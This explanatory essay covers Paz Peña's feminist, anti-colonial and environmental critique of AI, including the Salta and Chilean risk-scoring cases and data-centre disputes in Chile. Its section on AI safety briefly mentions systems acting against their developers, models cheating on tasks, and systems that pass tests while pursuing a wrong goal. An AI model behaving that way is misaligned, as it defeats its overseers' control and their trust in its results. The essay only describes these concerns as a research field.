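# Paz Peña's justice-based critique of AI and how it differs from AI ethics and AI safety

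## Who is Paz Peña, and what are AI ethics and AI safety?

Paz Peña is a researcher and author in Santiago, Chile, who writes about how digital technology affects people and places in Latin America. Her critique of artificial intelligence is justice-based, meaning that she starts with questions of power (who owns a system, who suffers from it, and who had a say in building it) rather than with how well the system works. Peña and her frequent co-author Joana Varon, who directs the Brazilian organisation Coding Rights, call their version "a feminist and anti-colonial critique".

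AI ethics and AI safety are better-known approaches to the dangers of AI than Peña's. People who work on AI ethics ask what values should guide the technology, and often publish their answers as lists of principles. People who work on AI safety try to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including systems that act against their developers' intentions. Peña agrees with some parts of each approach and disagrees with others.

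### From consent to data centres

Peña came to AI through her work on online consent, the kind people give by clicking "agree". In the late 2010s, the #MeToo movement and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited the data of Facebook users, had both put consent in the news. In *The ability to say NO on the Internet*, Peña and Varon found it strange that almost nobody connected the two. They wrote the piece to launch a longer study, which Coding Rights published on 8 March 2019.

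*Consent to our Data Bodies* (Peña and Varon, 2019) applies an argument from feminist writing on sex to data. A yes means little from someone who cannot realistically say no. Anyone who refuses a platform's terms loses the platform, and a person on a low wage may have a cheap data plan that makes WhatsApp the only chat app they can afford to use. Peña and Varon cite a test that found 99% of about 500 online contracts from popular American sites unreadable, but they doubt that readable contracts would change much. Some critics, whom they call "critical adherents", want shorter policies and a real choice to opt in. Others, the "consent agnostics", think that no better form can fix a bargain between such unequal parties. Peña and Varon clearly sympathize with the agnostics.

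The same year, they turned from companies to governments. *Decolonising AI* (2019), a chapter in the annual report GISWatch, criticised public agencies that use AI to manage the poor. Its main example was a system for predicting teenage pregnancy in the Argentine province of Salta. The chapter led to a larger project, Coding Rights' *Not My AI*. By April 2021, Varon and Peña had mapped 24 public-sector systems in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay that they thought likely to harm gender equality. They found the cases through desk research and a questionnaire to digital rights groups. Several were pilots or at an early stage, and the pair did not present the map as complete. It is good evidence that governments in the region were trying such systems, but it does not show how often the systems do harm. The project also produced the Oppressive AI framework, which has seven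 categories for judging a system's political effects.

In December 2021, Varon and Peña brought the two lines of work together in *Artificial intelligence and consent* by asking what consent can mean when a family must hand over its data to receive a benefit.

In 2021 Peña founded the Latin American Institute of Terraforming, which the Mozilla Foundation's *Paz Peña* profile describes as a platform for thinking about technology together with the ecological and climate crises. Terraforming is a science-fiction word for making another planet habitable, and the institute applies it to Earth. Her book *Tecnologías para un planeta en llamas* ("Technologies for a Burning Planet") followed in 2023. It criticizes "technocapitalism", which *Repensar las tecnologías para encontrar un lugar seguro en el mundo*, a review of the book by Cornejo Silva (2023), explains as the latest form of capitalist power,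 one that depends on a world made entirely of data. Also in 2023, the institute worked with two Paraguayan groups, one of them a rural women's committee, on how digital technology might fit into the energy transition in the countryside.

Peña later turned to data centres. As a Mozilla fellow she has studied the effects of AI data centres in Chile, Mexico and Uruguay, aiming to build a tool that communities and officials can use when they make policy. Her *Artificial Intelligence will Clash with Environmental Justice* predicted that 2025 would bring an "irreversible shift" in which a debate mainly about democracy and human rights would have to include water, energy and land. At that year's Mozilla Festival in Barcelona she sat on a panel whose speakers, according to ITPro's *More transparency needed on sprawling data center projects, activists claim*, accused governments of approving projects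 without talking to the people who live nearby. The Latin American Institute of Terraforming's 2025 posts include a set of urgent questions for a community that faces a data centre, and a joint civil society declaration for the AI Action Summit. As of January 2026, the newest entry on the institute's list was *DataCenterBoom!*, from 12 December 2025.

Peña's concern with the environment appeared early in her work, although it can look like a change of subject. Internet Policy Review's *Paz Peña* page lists her fields as technology, feminism and social justice, while her Mozilla profile puts "socio-environmental impacts" first. But in the GISWatch chapter, Peña and Varon already objected to the exploitation of "bodies and territories", and *Not My A.I.* (Varon and Peña, 2022) refers to "data and mineral extractivism". Extractivism means taking resources from a place or a people for profit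 made elsewhere. Peña first applied the idea to personal data, and it needed little change to cover lithium or a town's water.

### Feminist, anti-colonial and environmental criticism

The feminism in this work is about more than women. Its central idea is the "matrix of domination", which the American sociologist Patricia Hill Collins described in her book *Black Feminist Thought*. Race, class, gender and other inequalities work together, so neither a theory of sexism nor a theory of poverty describes the position of a poor indigenous woman by itself.

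Collins divided power into four domains, which Varon and Peña list in their 2021 article. The structural domain consists of the laws, markets and institutions that determine who gets what. The disciplinary domain consists of the offices and rules that manage and watch people. The hegemonic domain consists of the ideas that make this arrangement look natural, and the interpersonal domain is how people treat one another from day to day. A welfare office that scores families by computer would involve all four: the budget that made benefits scarce, the scoring software, the belief that poverty is a family's own fault, and the way a clerk treats a mother with a high score.

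Varon and Peña use the matrix to explain why consent fails. They argue that the more heavily these pressures affect someone, the less power that person has and the less their consent is likely to mean. Data protection law tends to assume a free and rational individual who weighs an offer and accepts it. In their view, that assumption is most accurate for comfortable people and least accurate for the people from whom the state demands the most data.

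The 2019 chapter also uses the word "transfeminist", which Peña and Varon take from the Mexican philosopher Sayak Valencia. For them it means a feminism that opposes using feminist movements to justify excluding people because of gender, migration, race or class.

An anti-colonial (or decolonial) approach traces present inequalities of power and knowledge to colonial rule and tries to undo them. Varon and Peña describe unequal power as two layers of extraction, in which a country's elites collect and classify the data of the poor, while foreign companies supply the "solution" and profit from what their systems learn from the data. On knowledge, they rely on the Ecuadorian scholar Paola Ricaurte, who thinks enthusiasm for big data rests on three mistaken assumptions: that data reflects reality, that analysing it yields the most valuable and accurate knowledge, and that the results help people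 make better decisions.

Varon and Peña acknowledge that signing a software contract is different from conquering a country. They write that the old colonisation relied on violence, while the new kind uses subtler tools, including individual consent. They claim continuity between the two in who ranks whom and who profits. This claim is more convincing when they point to a particular programme, with its contractor and its consent form, than when they write about Silicon Valley at large.

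Environmental justice is about who lives with the pollution and the water shortage, and whether those people had any say. This is different from how much carbon an industry emits in total. A data centre with a small global footprint could still be a serious problem for one town in a drought. At RightsCon, a digital rights conference held in Costa Rica in 2023, Peña said that the production chain behind digital technology pushes its social and environmental effects onto the most marginalised populations. She often writes of "territories", which in Latin American usage means land together with the communities, the water and the ways of life that belong to it.

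### AI ethics and AI safety

AI ethics is a field of research, but the public mostly encounters it as lists of principles. Companies, governments and international bodies publish principles such as fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy to guide how people build and use AI. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which 193 states adopted in November 2021, is among the broadest. Bot Populi's *Artificial Intelligence and the Feminist Decolonial Imagination*, an essay whose politics are close to those of Peña's work, credits it with covering the whole life of a system, from design to disposal, and with paying special attention to gender equality, cultural diversity and the environment. Ethics principles can therefore address some of what Peña cares about. But the essay argues that no such framework will become real unless people remember that AI is "a matter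 of power". Varon and Peña's project takes a similar position. Coding Rights' *Why Is Artificial Intelligence a Feminist Issue?* says the purpose of a feminist view is to "go beyond" talk of ethical, human-centred or transparent AI and to look for imbalances of power.

AI safety covers a wide range of harms. One is misuse, as when a criminal uses a model to help break into a hospital's network. Another is accidents, in which a system fails under conditions its developers never tested. A third is loss of control, in which a system might act against its developers' intentions in a way they could not easily stop. The most extreme is existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many people in the field test models for hacking ability or study why a model cheats on its tasks, and they can do this work without holding any view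 about extinction.

Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue what its developers or users intend, rather than some other goal that its training happened to reward. This is difficult because developers shape modern systems with examples and feedback instead of programming goals directly, so a system can behave well in tests and still have learned the wrong goal.

AI ethics and AI safety focus on different problems, and researchers in the two fields have often fought. Some ethics researchers complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, while some safety researchers answer that listing values does nothing to make a powerful system follow them. A critic outside both fields may be tempted to treat them as one "mainstream" because both have ties to the same companies and can do their work without asking who should own the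 technology.

An argument against one field may therefore not apply to the other. Even if fairness principles mainly serve to improve a company's image, alignment could still be a real technical problem. Similarly, if a billionaire talks about the apocalypse because it is good marketing, that does not weaken the case for testing a model before its release. People in the two fields can also disagree about the same system. A benefit-scoring system that does exactly what a ministry wanted is aligned with the ministry in the narrow sense, but it may still treat poor families unjustly, and Peña's criticism begins with that possibility.

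### Which words are Peña's

Peña co-wrote most of her work on AI. She and Varon wrote the consent study, the GISWatch chapter, the Not My AI report and the 2021 article together, and a reader cannot tell from these which of them holds a given view more strongly. Peña speaks for herself in the book, the Mozilla essay and interviews, while the institute's statements usually use "we".

In 2019 Peña and Varon hoped for an "emancipatory AI" and wanted transfeminist values embedded in AI systems. In an interview for the Spanish newspaper *El País* (Mussa (2023)), the journalist Yasna Mussa asked Peña whether a feminist AI could exist. Peña said it was impossible, because a database has to make each person either A or B, which is what feminism tries to get away from. But she then said that there must be an AI outside technocapitalism, and spoke of what "this feminist AI" would need to do. She may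 have changed her mind since 2019, she and Varon may never have quite agreed, or she may have used "feminist AI" in two senses within one answer.

The interview is also the main place where Peña comments on stories about the end of the world, but it is weak evidence of her view of existential risk. The conversation was about a book on climate, and her remarks grouped together climate defeatism, billionaires' plans for outer space and the makers of AI. When Mussa mentioned that AI is often described as either a marvel or a threat to humanity, Peña replied that people had forgotten that the technology has an owner. She neither estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction nor called it impossible. She cannot have been responding to the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that hundreds of researchers and executives signed, because the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit,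 released it about three weeks after the interview came out on 8 May 2023.

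## Why does Peña think AI ethics principles start from the wrong question?

Peña objects that lists of AI ethics principles take the system for granted and address only how to make it behave well. She developed this argument with Varon in Coding Rights' *Not My AI*. They acknowledge that computer scientists have tried to define fairness mathematically and that many organisations have written ethical standards. They then turn to a 2020 survey by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which compared published sets of AI principles and found growing agreement on eight themes: privacy, safety and security, fairness, transparency, human control, accountability, professional responsibility, and the promotion of human values.

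Varon and Peña complain that none of this consensus comes from "a debate on power dynamics". Before asking how to build a system, they would ask why anyone wants it, who requested it, who profits, who loses, whether it oppresses a particular group and whether it should exist. A fairness audit of a welfare score might compare error rates between ethnic groups, but it would not examine why the ministry scores poor families at all. In their article on consent, they ask why nobody runs a pilot "predestining young rich white politicians to corruption".

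The order of the questions matters because governments find it hard to drop a system once they have adopted it. Varon and Peña would therefore reverse the technology industry's habit of releasing first and looking for harm later. Their questions are good ones whatever the Harvard survey shows, but the survey supports their view less than they suggest. It lists shared themes and leaves out whatever only a few documents raise, so it cannot show that no set of principles deals with power.

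### The Oppressive AI framework

Varon and Peña turned these questions into seven categories, which they drew from earlier criticism (much of it about the United States) and from two Latin American cases:

- Surveillance of the poor. Agencies turn poverty into machine-readable data, and software judges people on benefits while wealthier people deal with a human being.
- Embedded racism. Software repeats existing discrimination. One of their examples is a 2018 test of three commercial face-analysis systems, which made the most errors on darker-skinned women and the fewest on lighter-skinned men.
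- Patriarchal by design. A system assumes two fixed genders or reinforces old gender roles. Brazilian agencies that used facial recognition to control access to public services did not track errors by group, so they could not know whether they were shutting out transgender people.
- Colonial extractivism of data bodies and territories. Companies take personal data, and the minerals for their hardware, from places that see little of the profit.
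- Automation of neoliberal policies. Software helps a government to narrow its services to selected individuals and cut spending, instead of guaranteeing the services to everyone.
- Precarious labour. Badly paid workers label the images and clean the databases.
- Lack of transparency. Outsiders cannot inspect the system, which for Varon and Peña includes the people, places and values behind the code.

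Embedded racism and lack of transparency are close to items on the Harvard list. The categories on neoliberal policy, labour and extractivism are much further from it, because a system could be accurate, transparent and fair to every ethnic group and still help a government cut its welfare budget.

As a test, the framework is loose. It has no weights or thresholds, and its authors call it a work in progress. They built it partly from the cases in Salta and Chile and then applied it to the same two cases, so we would expect a close fit: one "ticks all the boxes" and the other most of them. Both cases also come from their map of 24 systems in courts, schools, policing, benefits and health, which they compiled by looking for likely harm. The map has gaps, partly because governments announce projects to the press and then publish little more. They also say a system is "pretty likely" to be oppressive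 if it neither exposes the powerful nor involves its users in its development. By that rule, a lot of harmless software would count as probably oppressive, such as a hospital's program for reading X-rays.

### Predicting teenage pregnancy in Salta

On 11 April 2018, Juan Manuel Urtubey, the governor of the Argentine province of Salta, said on television that technology could identify, five or six years ahead and by name and address, which girls were "86 per cent predestined" to have a teenage pregnancy. He was referring to the Plataforma Tecnológica de Intervención Social, which the province's Ministry of Early Childhood had developed with Microsoft. That week, the Argentine Congress began hearings on legalising abortion, which Urtubey opposed.

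The public learned about the method mainly from a post by a Microsoft developer. According to El Cronista's *¿Sirven los algoritmos para tomar decisiones sobre políticas públicas?*, he described a dataset of more than 200,000 residents of the city of Salta, including over 12,000 girls and young women aged 10 to 19. It covered their age, ethnicity, country of origin, disabilities, neighbourhood and housing, including whether the bathroom had hot water. Hagerty, Aranda and Jemio (2023), in *Predictive puericulture in Argentina*, add that the ministry sought no information from boys or men, and that the data apparently contained nothing on contraception, sex education, abortion or sexual violence. Varon and Peña object that the system blamed girls for pregnancies "as if a child could be conceived without a sperm". They point out that for the youngest girls, pregnancy could only result from sexual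 violence.

The Applied Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires examined the developer's post and found serious errors. He had tested the model on data he had also used to train it. A model can partly memorise its training cases, so this kind of test makes it look more accurate than it would be for girls outside that data. The survey answers were also unreliable. Luciana Ferrer, a researcher at the laboratory, noted that many teenagers would not tell an interviewer about a pregnancy or an abortion, and that some privileged families had access to safe abortions. A model trained on such answers would overstate the link between pregnancy and poverty.

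The laboratory also objected that the data were inadequate for answering the question. The survey recorded a girl's household circumstances and whether she was pregnant or had ever been. To learn which circumstances come five years before a pregnancy, researchers would have to follow girls over time.

Ferrer told El Cronista that the work was badly done and that careful people could do it better. Varon and Peña disagree with her on the second point, because they doubt that anyone should draw conclusions from such a database. A more accurate model would have given the same ministry a better list of girls. One of the ministry's partners was Fundación CONIN, a charity whose founder opposed abortion, contraception and sex education in schools. Varon and Peña thought the promise of prediction gave opponents of abortion "the perfect excuse" to call legalisation unnecessary.

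Their account of how the governor used the system is well supported. It is less clear that anyone built it for that purpose, since a ministry official said the data came mainly from 2016 and 2017, before the hearings. Hagerty and colleagues connect the platform with *puericultura*, an early twentieth-century branch of eugenics in which Argentine doctors supervised mothers to improve the population. They present this as a continuity of ideas and practices, without claiming that one simply caused the other.

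Ordinary standards of accuracy and openness were enough to condemn the Salta system, but the case shows how late such principles can be applied. When the laboratory published its criticism in 2018, officials had already interviewed the girls and stored their answers.

Despite the criticism, other Argentine provinces adopted the system, as did La Guajira in Colombia. In September 2019 Brazil's Ministry of Citizenship signed a six-month agreement with Microsoft for a trial based on the Salta project. The agreement freed Microsoft from responsibility for any damage. When Varon and Peña asked for the results in 2020, the ministry replied that it was not using the technology and had no information on its margin of error.

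In Salta, the World Wide Web Foundation had urged the ministry to publish a technical report, document the platform's effects and explain how the model related to the causes of teenage pregnancy, but the ministry did none of this. The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 188*. It is unclear whether the province still uses the platform.

### Scoring children in Chile

Chile's Sistema Alerta Niñez ("Childhood Alert System") had better-qualified designers. President Sebastián Piñera announced a plan for an early warning system in March 2018, and university centres in Auckland and Santiago developed the pilot. They used a predictive risk model, which works by correlation, according to CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University. The designers took records of children who had suffered harm or neglect, identified the family conditions that came before, and trained the model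 to find similar conditions in other children. The ministry could then run the model over its databases, perhaps once a month, and give every child a score.

Municipal child-protection offices, called Local Childhood Offices, would use the scores to decide which families to contact first, and could approach families who had never asked for help. In *The Child Alert System*, Valderrama (2021) found that poor homes were over-represented both in the harms the model learned to predict and in its predictions. He also criticised the ministry for running a tender that was geared toward a single bidder and had no criteria for data ethics, and for using the word "pilot" to excuse its secrecy.

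A few months into the pilot, officials decided they needed a bias audit. The Spanish consultancy Eticas carried it out with money from the Inter-American Development Bank, and the government refused to give Varon and Peña the results. Their charge of racial bias therefore rests on warnings from children's rights groups and research about racism in Chile, not on the scores. But the developers had little reason to write that in Chile, "frankly, we do not see similar concerns regarding race", given that the 2017 census counted more than two million indigenous people.

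The government's main assurance was that the score was one input and that people made the decisions. Varon and Peña doubt that staff would readily overrule it. The state had paid for the tool and designed the offices with it in mind, and people tend to trust a computer's output over their own experience. AI safety researchers also worry about this weakness in human oversight. Valderrama's findings give the government some support. Once the system reached the offices, he found, officials expected less of the score and used the system more for managing cases. Varon and Peña admit that nobody had studied how caseworkers responded to a high score.

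Chile has since written this kind of risk detection into law. A 2022 statute requires Local Childhood Offices to look for early signs of risk with a "targeting instrument", and all 345 communes in the country must have an office, according to Subsecretaría de la Niñez's *Informe Tercer Trimestre 2025* (2026). In May 2022, officials were planning to consult the public on the instrument's regulation, according to Ministerio de Desarrollo Social y Familia's *Acta COSOC sesión 8* (2022), but the law already required the instrument.

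Diario Oficial's *Regula aspectos técnicos y de funcionamiento del Sistema de Información* (2026), a March 2026 resolution containing the latest rules, normally lets staff process a child's data only after the child has entered an office, but it makes an exception for the targeting instrument. Staff must use personal accounts and sign a yearly confidentiality agreement, and the ministry must watch for suspicious use. These rules protect families from prying officials but give them no say in whether the state should score their children. The resolution never mentions Sistema Alerta Niñez, so it is unclear whether the offices still use the original model. Secrecy also remains a problem across government. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026) reported that Chile's transparency council, in a September 2025 review,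 found gaps in public information about automated systems that affect access to benefits.

### Consent without the power to refuse

Families in the Chilean pilot signed a letter of acceptance, but Varon and Peña argue that they had to sign it to receive support and that the state did not clearly explain how it would use their data. There was also a sample letter for families that wanted to decline, in which they declared that they had decided "in full knowledge of the potential benefits of this service". In Colombia, people who refused to let Sisbén, a system that ranks households for social programmes, share their data risked losing their benefits.

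Consent can make an otherwise wrong act permissible, as with sex or a loan. Varon and Peña extend their earlier argument about online platforms to the state. A family that depends on a benefit cannot refuse to share its data, they argue, so its signature does not justify what the state then does with that data. They borrow a phrase from the feminist writer Sara Ahmed, who describes being subordinate as being "deprived of no".

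The order of events in Chile strengthens their case. According to the Ministerio de Desarrollo Social y Familia's *Monitoreo y Seguimiento Oferta Pública 2021*, the programme served families who agreed to take part after the system had detected them. A family could refuse the visits, but only after the system had scored it. The developers thought public approval would be "somewhat simpler" to get in Chile because people were used to handing over data for benefits. They also recommended starting with newborns, since new parents are more open to help. Both observations may be true, but when people hand over data because they need benefits, that is weak evidence that they agree to it.

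Many data protection laws also let governments process data in the public interest without consent. Varon and Peña respond by asking whose interest an unequal system serves. That is a reasonable question, but it shifts the dispute from consent to whether the programme does any good.

Varon and Peña want consent to become collective. Ahmed thinks people in secure positions may have a duty to say no on behalf of those for whom refusing is too risky. Varon and Peña take their legal model from the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which bars states from relocating a people without its free, prior and informed consent. Applied to AI, this would mean that affected groups take part from the first idea and can withdraw later. They note that critics of this model ask why one side should only approve or reject a plan that the other side wrote.

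Many indigenous peoples have institutions that can speak for them. Poor families spread across a city usually do not, so it is hard to say who could refuse on their behalf. Child protection is harder still, because the person who refuses is normally a parent and the person in danger is the child. A collective veto could stop a discriminatory programme, but it could also mean that a child in a violent home goes unnoticed. Varon and Peña do not resolve this conflict.

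### Can AI be feminist?

In the 2019 GISWatch chapter, Peña and Varon suggested working towards the "emancipatory AI" they hoped for by judging real AI projects against values proposed in workshops. Coding Rights ran these workshops with a card game, the Oracle for Transfeminist Futures, in which participants proposed values for imagined technologies. Their values included autonomy, consent, decentralisation, accountability and security. This was another list of values, sharing accountability and security with the Harvard list, and it differed mainly in being written by workshop participants.

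Peña told Mussa in 2023 that a feminist AI was impossible because a database makes each person A or B. The 2019 chapter had already criticized data systems for replacing a person's "social identity" with a "system identity" that the person has no room to renegotiate. Her 2023 reason is too strong if taken literally, since a database can hold many categories or none. But a welfare office must still decide whether to visit a family, and a mother cannot easily contest the category that put her on the list.

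If Peña is right that the problem lies in classification itself, designing the system with better values cannot remove it, and the question of whether to build the system becomes more pressing. She did not reject all AI, however. In the same answer, she called for AI outside technocapitalism and for people to stop treating technology as a magic wand.

### Replies from developers and regulators

The best argument for risk scores is that they may find children whom nobody has reported. Alejandra Candia, a Chilean undersecretary, said the system would reach children before their problems became irreversible. A 2016 promotional video from Salta's ministry, which Hagerty and colleagues describe, features a boy with Down's syndrome and kidney disease. His mother had never asked CONIN for help, and Microsoft's software flagged him from his data, though this software may not be the pregnancy platform.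 Supporters will see a sick child whom the state would have missed, while critics will object that his family came under observation without asking.

An office that doesn't use a score also has to choose whom to visit. It relies on reports from teachers and neighbours and on its staff's hunches, all of which can be prejudiced. A fair judgement of a score would compare it with those decisions, but the Oppressive AI framework doesn't provide for that comparison. Varon and Peña do cite a 2020 British study as evidence that machine learning predicts poorly in children's social care. If that finding holds elsewhere, it damages the developers' case more directly than any of the framework's seven categories.

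The Auckland centre had faced this dispute before, over a tool it built to help child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screen calls about children. In *Automating Inequality*, the American political scientist Virginia Eubanks described the tool as an example of profiling the poor. The county published a point-by-point rebuttal. Eubanks answered that the tool has data on families who use public services but not on those who pay for private help, so poorer families get higher scores and more scrutiny. Careful staff cannot fully correct for this, because they never see the families missing from the data. Valderrama's finding about poor homes suggests that Chile had a similar problem.

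Governments do sometimes ask whether a system should exist. In 2015 Anne Tolley, New Zealand's social development minister, stopped a study that would have scored newborns and then checked whether the predictions came true. She wrote "Not on my watch" on the briefing paper. The study's leader, Rhema Vaithianathan, later co-directed the centre that worked on the Chilean system.

Later rules have taken up part of Peña's objection. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation, which is not binding, calls on governments to use AI only where it is proportionate to a legitimate aim, and never for social scoring or mass surveillance. In 2022, Varon and Peña still argued that talk of ethical, fair or human-centred AI failed "to address the overall picture".

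The European Union's AI Act is binding, though not in Latin America. Since February 2025 it has banned several uses of AI, including some kinds of social scoring, exploiting people's poverty, age or disability to distort their behaviour in harmful ways, and predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime. For these uses, lawmakers have asked Peña's question and answered no. But the Act treats software that decides who qualifies for public benefits as high-risk, so a government may use it under certain conditions. One condition is that the agency that wants to use the system must itself assess the effects on people's rights.

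## What does Peña say is hidden by talk of AI saving or ending the world?

Peña talks about doomsday stories in relation to the climate before she turns to AI. She told Mussa that people have absorbed a defeatist idea that the world is ending, and that this suits the powerful because it "depoliticises" everyone else. Someone who thinks the end is certain has little reason to vote, organise or attend a planning meeting. She said technology heroes then appear and promise to save everyone with a new invention. Her examples were Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk, who plan to go into space and move polluting companies there.

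Peña said that the apocalyptic story is also marketing, because it lets the people who create AI announce that they are thinking of humanity. She blamed technology journalists for portraying these people as gods and then reporting their solutions to the climate crisis with little criticism. She noticed that her own book had so far interested only journalists who cover the environment.

The climate argument does not carry over directly to AI, because a billionaire who promises to fix the climate is offering a remedy for damage that many others caused, while an AI company that talks about extinction is warning people about its own product. This looks like odd marketing, but critics usually explain that the warning makes the product seem extraordinarily powerful and the company seem like the right one to build it. Peña's comment fits this explanation, though she did not state it herself.

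Her claim that doom makes people passive has some support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about existential risk from AI have not mobilised the public in a lasting way. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect extinction with their own lives. People worried more about harms closer to home, such as losing a job or damage to mental health, and the team tested messages about such harms on 1,063 respondents. But this suggests only that messages about extinction fail to move people, whereas Peña's word "depoliticises" implies that they make active people give up.

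### What the cloud is made of

Peña told Mussa that AI has an owner and an ideology, and that every technology has material effects. Words like "the cloud" make it sound as if computing happens nowhere. According to Cornejo Silva, Peña calls this "digital immateriality" in her book and responds by listing the metals, water, electricity and discarded machines involved, along with the land that companies need for all of them.

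Lithium and copper matter most to Chile, which mines large amounts of both. The book also describes a dispute over nickel in Guatemala, where sixteen Maya Q'eqchi' communities took the government to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights over mining permits on indigenous land. Mining these metals gives reason to doubt that "green" technology is harmless, but it is a weaker argument about AI in particular. Most lithium goes into batteries, mainly for electric cars, and the world would need it even if nobody built another language model.

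The book's point about water applies more directly. Data centres need constant cooling, and Peña argues that the companies' figures leave out the water that power stations use to generate the centres' electricity, which she says is much more. A data centre that stops cooling with water may therefore still depend on a lot of water used elsewhere. The amount depends on the power source, since solar panels need far less water than a coal plant. In her Mozilla essay, Peña adds electronic waste, citing an estimate that generative AI could produce between 1.2 and 5 million metric tons of it by 2030. The top of that range is about four times the bottom, so the estimate is very uncertain.

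Peña also told Mussa that large technology companies use AI to help the fossil-fuel industry expand. She gave no example in the interview, but the point matters because measurements of a data centre's own footprint would not include this effect. A company could run its servers entirely on solar power and still sell an oil producer software for finding new wells.

This is partly why she writes "Capitalocene" instead of the more familiar "Anthropocene", a proposed name for the age in which humans have become the main force changing the planet. Peña thought it made no sense to write about the power of a few companies with a word that implies the whole species is to blame. "Capitalocene" locates the cause in an economic system, and so covers the extraction of data and minerals as well as the burning of oil. The term helps distinguish the responsibility of a miner in the Atacama from that of a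 shareholder in California, but it is less useful for explaining the Soviet Union, which did enormous environmental damage without private shareholders.

Her objection to the technology heroes is therefore mostly about who decides. She told Mussa that the climate crisis is political and that governments are letting a handful of companies answer it with technology, which she considers important but not fundamental. She proposes a "just digital transition", in which governments would put binding social and environmental policy above digitalisation, make equipment last longer and require large technology companies to certify their climate footprint. Workers and affected communities would contribute to that assessment. Society would also have to be able to refuse technologies whose environmental damage it cannot justify.

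According to Cornejo Silva, Peña wants to convert technocapitalism to serve climate goals, not end it. In the interview, Peña goes further and calls for an AI outside technocapitalism. She may see the first as a policy for now and the second as a long-term hope, but she does not connect them.

Since then, her institute, the Latin American Institute of Terraforming, has written more directly about AI. In March 2025 it published *¿Qué diablos es la Inteligencia Artificial sostenible?* ("What the hell is sustainable AI?"), a few weeks after its joint declaration for the AI Action Summit, an international meeting in Paris. The subtitle of *DataCenterBoom!* means "When the cloud moves into our territory".

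### Google in Cerrillos

Residents of Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, have argued with Google about a data centre since 2019. The original design would have pumped 169 litres of groundwater per second from the Santiago Central Aquifer, which supplies a large part of the city's population. That is about 14.6 million litres a day if the pumps ran continuously. Chile's environmental authorities approved the project in February 2020.

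Roa Núñez (2026), in *Solicitan a CIDH pedir explicaciones a Chile por cambiar regulaciones*, describes what followed. Residents and the municipality went to an environmental court. Google proposed air cooling instead, and the environmental assessment service (SEA) decided the change needed no new assessment. The municipality and thirteen residents then dropped out, leaving one woman to continue the case. In February 2024 the court partly annulled the permit because the assessment had ignored the effect of climate change on the aquifer. That September Google gave up the original design.

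Google returned in mid-2026 with a 200-million-dollar project on 23 hectares. Parra (2026) reports in *Google cambia agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile* that the project would use 63 air-cooled chillers, a 120-megawatt substation and 44 diesel generators for power cuts. On 16 October 2026, SEA ruled that the project did not need an environmental impact assessment.

In the meantime, a decree from Gabriel Boric's presidency, in force since January 2026, had raised the amount of fuel a site may store without an assessment and exempted short power lines. The project's figures come from OhMyGeek!'s *Google evita la evaluación ambiental de su nuevo data center en Cerrillos* (2026).

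| | Google's plan | Assessment required before 2026 | Assessment required now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored diesel | 695.9 tonnes | Above 80 tonnes | Above 1,000 tonnes |
| Power line | 400 metres | Above 23 kilovolts | Above 23 kilovolts and longer than 2 kilometres |
| Generators | 120.25 megawatts | Power plants above 3 megawatts | Power plants above 3 megawatts |

Under the old rule, the diesel alone would have required an assessment. The generators are forty times over the limit for a power plant, but SEA accepted that they would only provide backup.

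In August 2026 several organisations, including the local environmental group Mosacat, asked the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights to demand an explanation from Chile. They point out that the decree raised the thresholds for storing fuel to between 12 and 83 times their previous levels but didn't change those for producing it. Data centres store fuel but don't produce it. This is good circumstantial evidence that officials had data centres in mind, although the decree also covers other businesses that store fuel. Peña had already made a similar complaint about the region. According to Shafaqna's *Latin America faces backlash over AI Data Centers’ environmental impact*, a summary of a Guardian report, she thinks Chile and Brazil court foreign investors with tax breaks and deregulated approvals, often at the expense of environmental safeguards.

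The residents did win a new design that takes no groundwater for cooling, which Google proposed only after they had gone to court. But air cooling usually needs more electricity, and neighbours now worry about noise, heat and diesel. El Ciudadano's *Organizaciones denunciaron impactos que tendría data center de Google en Cerrillos* (2026) reported that Mosacat took these concerns to the regional council's environment committee in November 2026. There is some basis for the worry about heat. Global Voices' *The human cost of the data center push in Latin America* (2026) reports that journalists in Uruguay used 25 years of NASA satellite data to show that a state-owned data centre there measurably warms its surroundings. An assessment is meant to establish whether the Cerrillos site would do the same.

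The case fits Peña's argument about ownership and decisions well, but it fits an argument about AI less well because Google applied for its first permit three years before ChatGPT came out. Data centres also store photographs, run payment systems and stream films. AI is the main reason companies are now building so many, but it would be wrong to attribute every litre and generator in Cerrillos to AI.

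### Jobs, cooling and clean power

The Cerrillos project is one of dozens of data centre projects in Chile. According to industry figures that Parra cites, the country has 36 data centres in operation and another 34 planned, most of them on the outskirts of Santiago. Global Voices counts 66 projects in 2026, compared with six in 2017.

Supporters make an economic case for data centres. The Inter-American Development Bank expects investment in Latin American data centres to double between 2024 and 2029, which could help economies that have grown slowly for years, according to Semafor's *Latin America sees data center boom* (2025). Jobs are the weakest part of the case. Building a data centre takes many workers, but most centres need only a dozen or a few dozen people to run, according to Global Voices. Agência Pública's *Data centers hide behind NDAs and secrets to settle in Latin America*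 (2025) summarises a cross-border investigation that found no basis for promises of hundreds of thousands of direct and indirect jobs.

The companies have a better answer on cooling. Google also switched to air cooling in Uruguay, where protesters had objected to its plans during the worst drought in 74 years. Its first plan there would have used 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day, as much as 55,000 people use at home. Air cooling is a technical solution to the water problem, although companies in both countries adopted it under pressure. Water use also varies widely between sites. UNDP's *Data in the Clouds, Centers on the Ground* says that a relatively small centre can use up to 25.5 million litres a year, which the first Cerrillos design could have pumped in less than two days.

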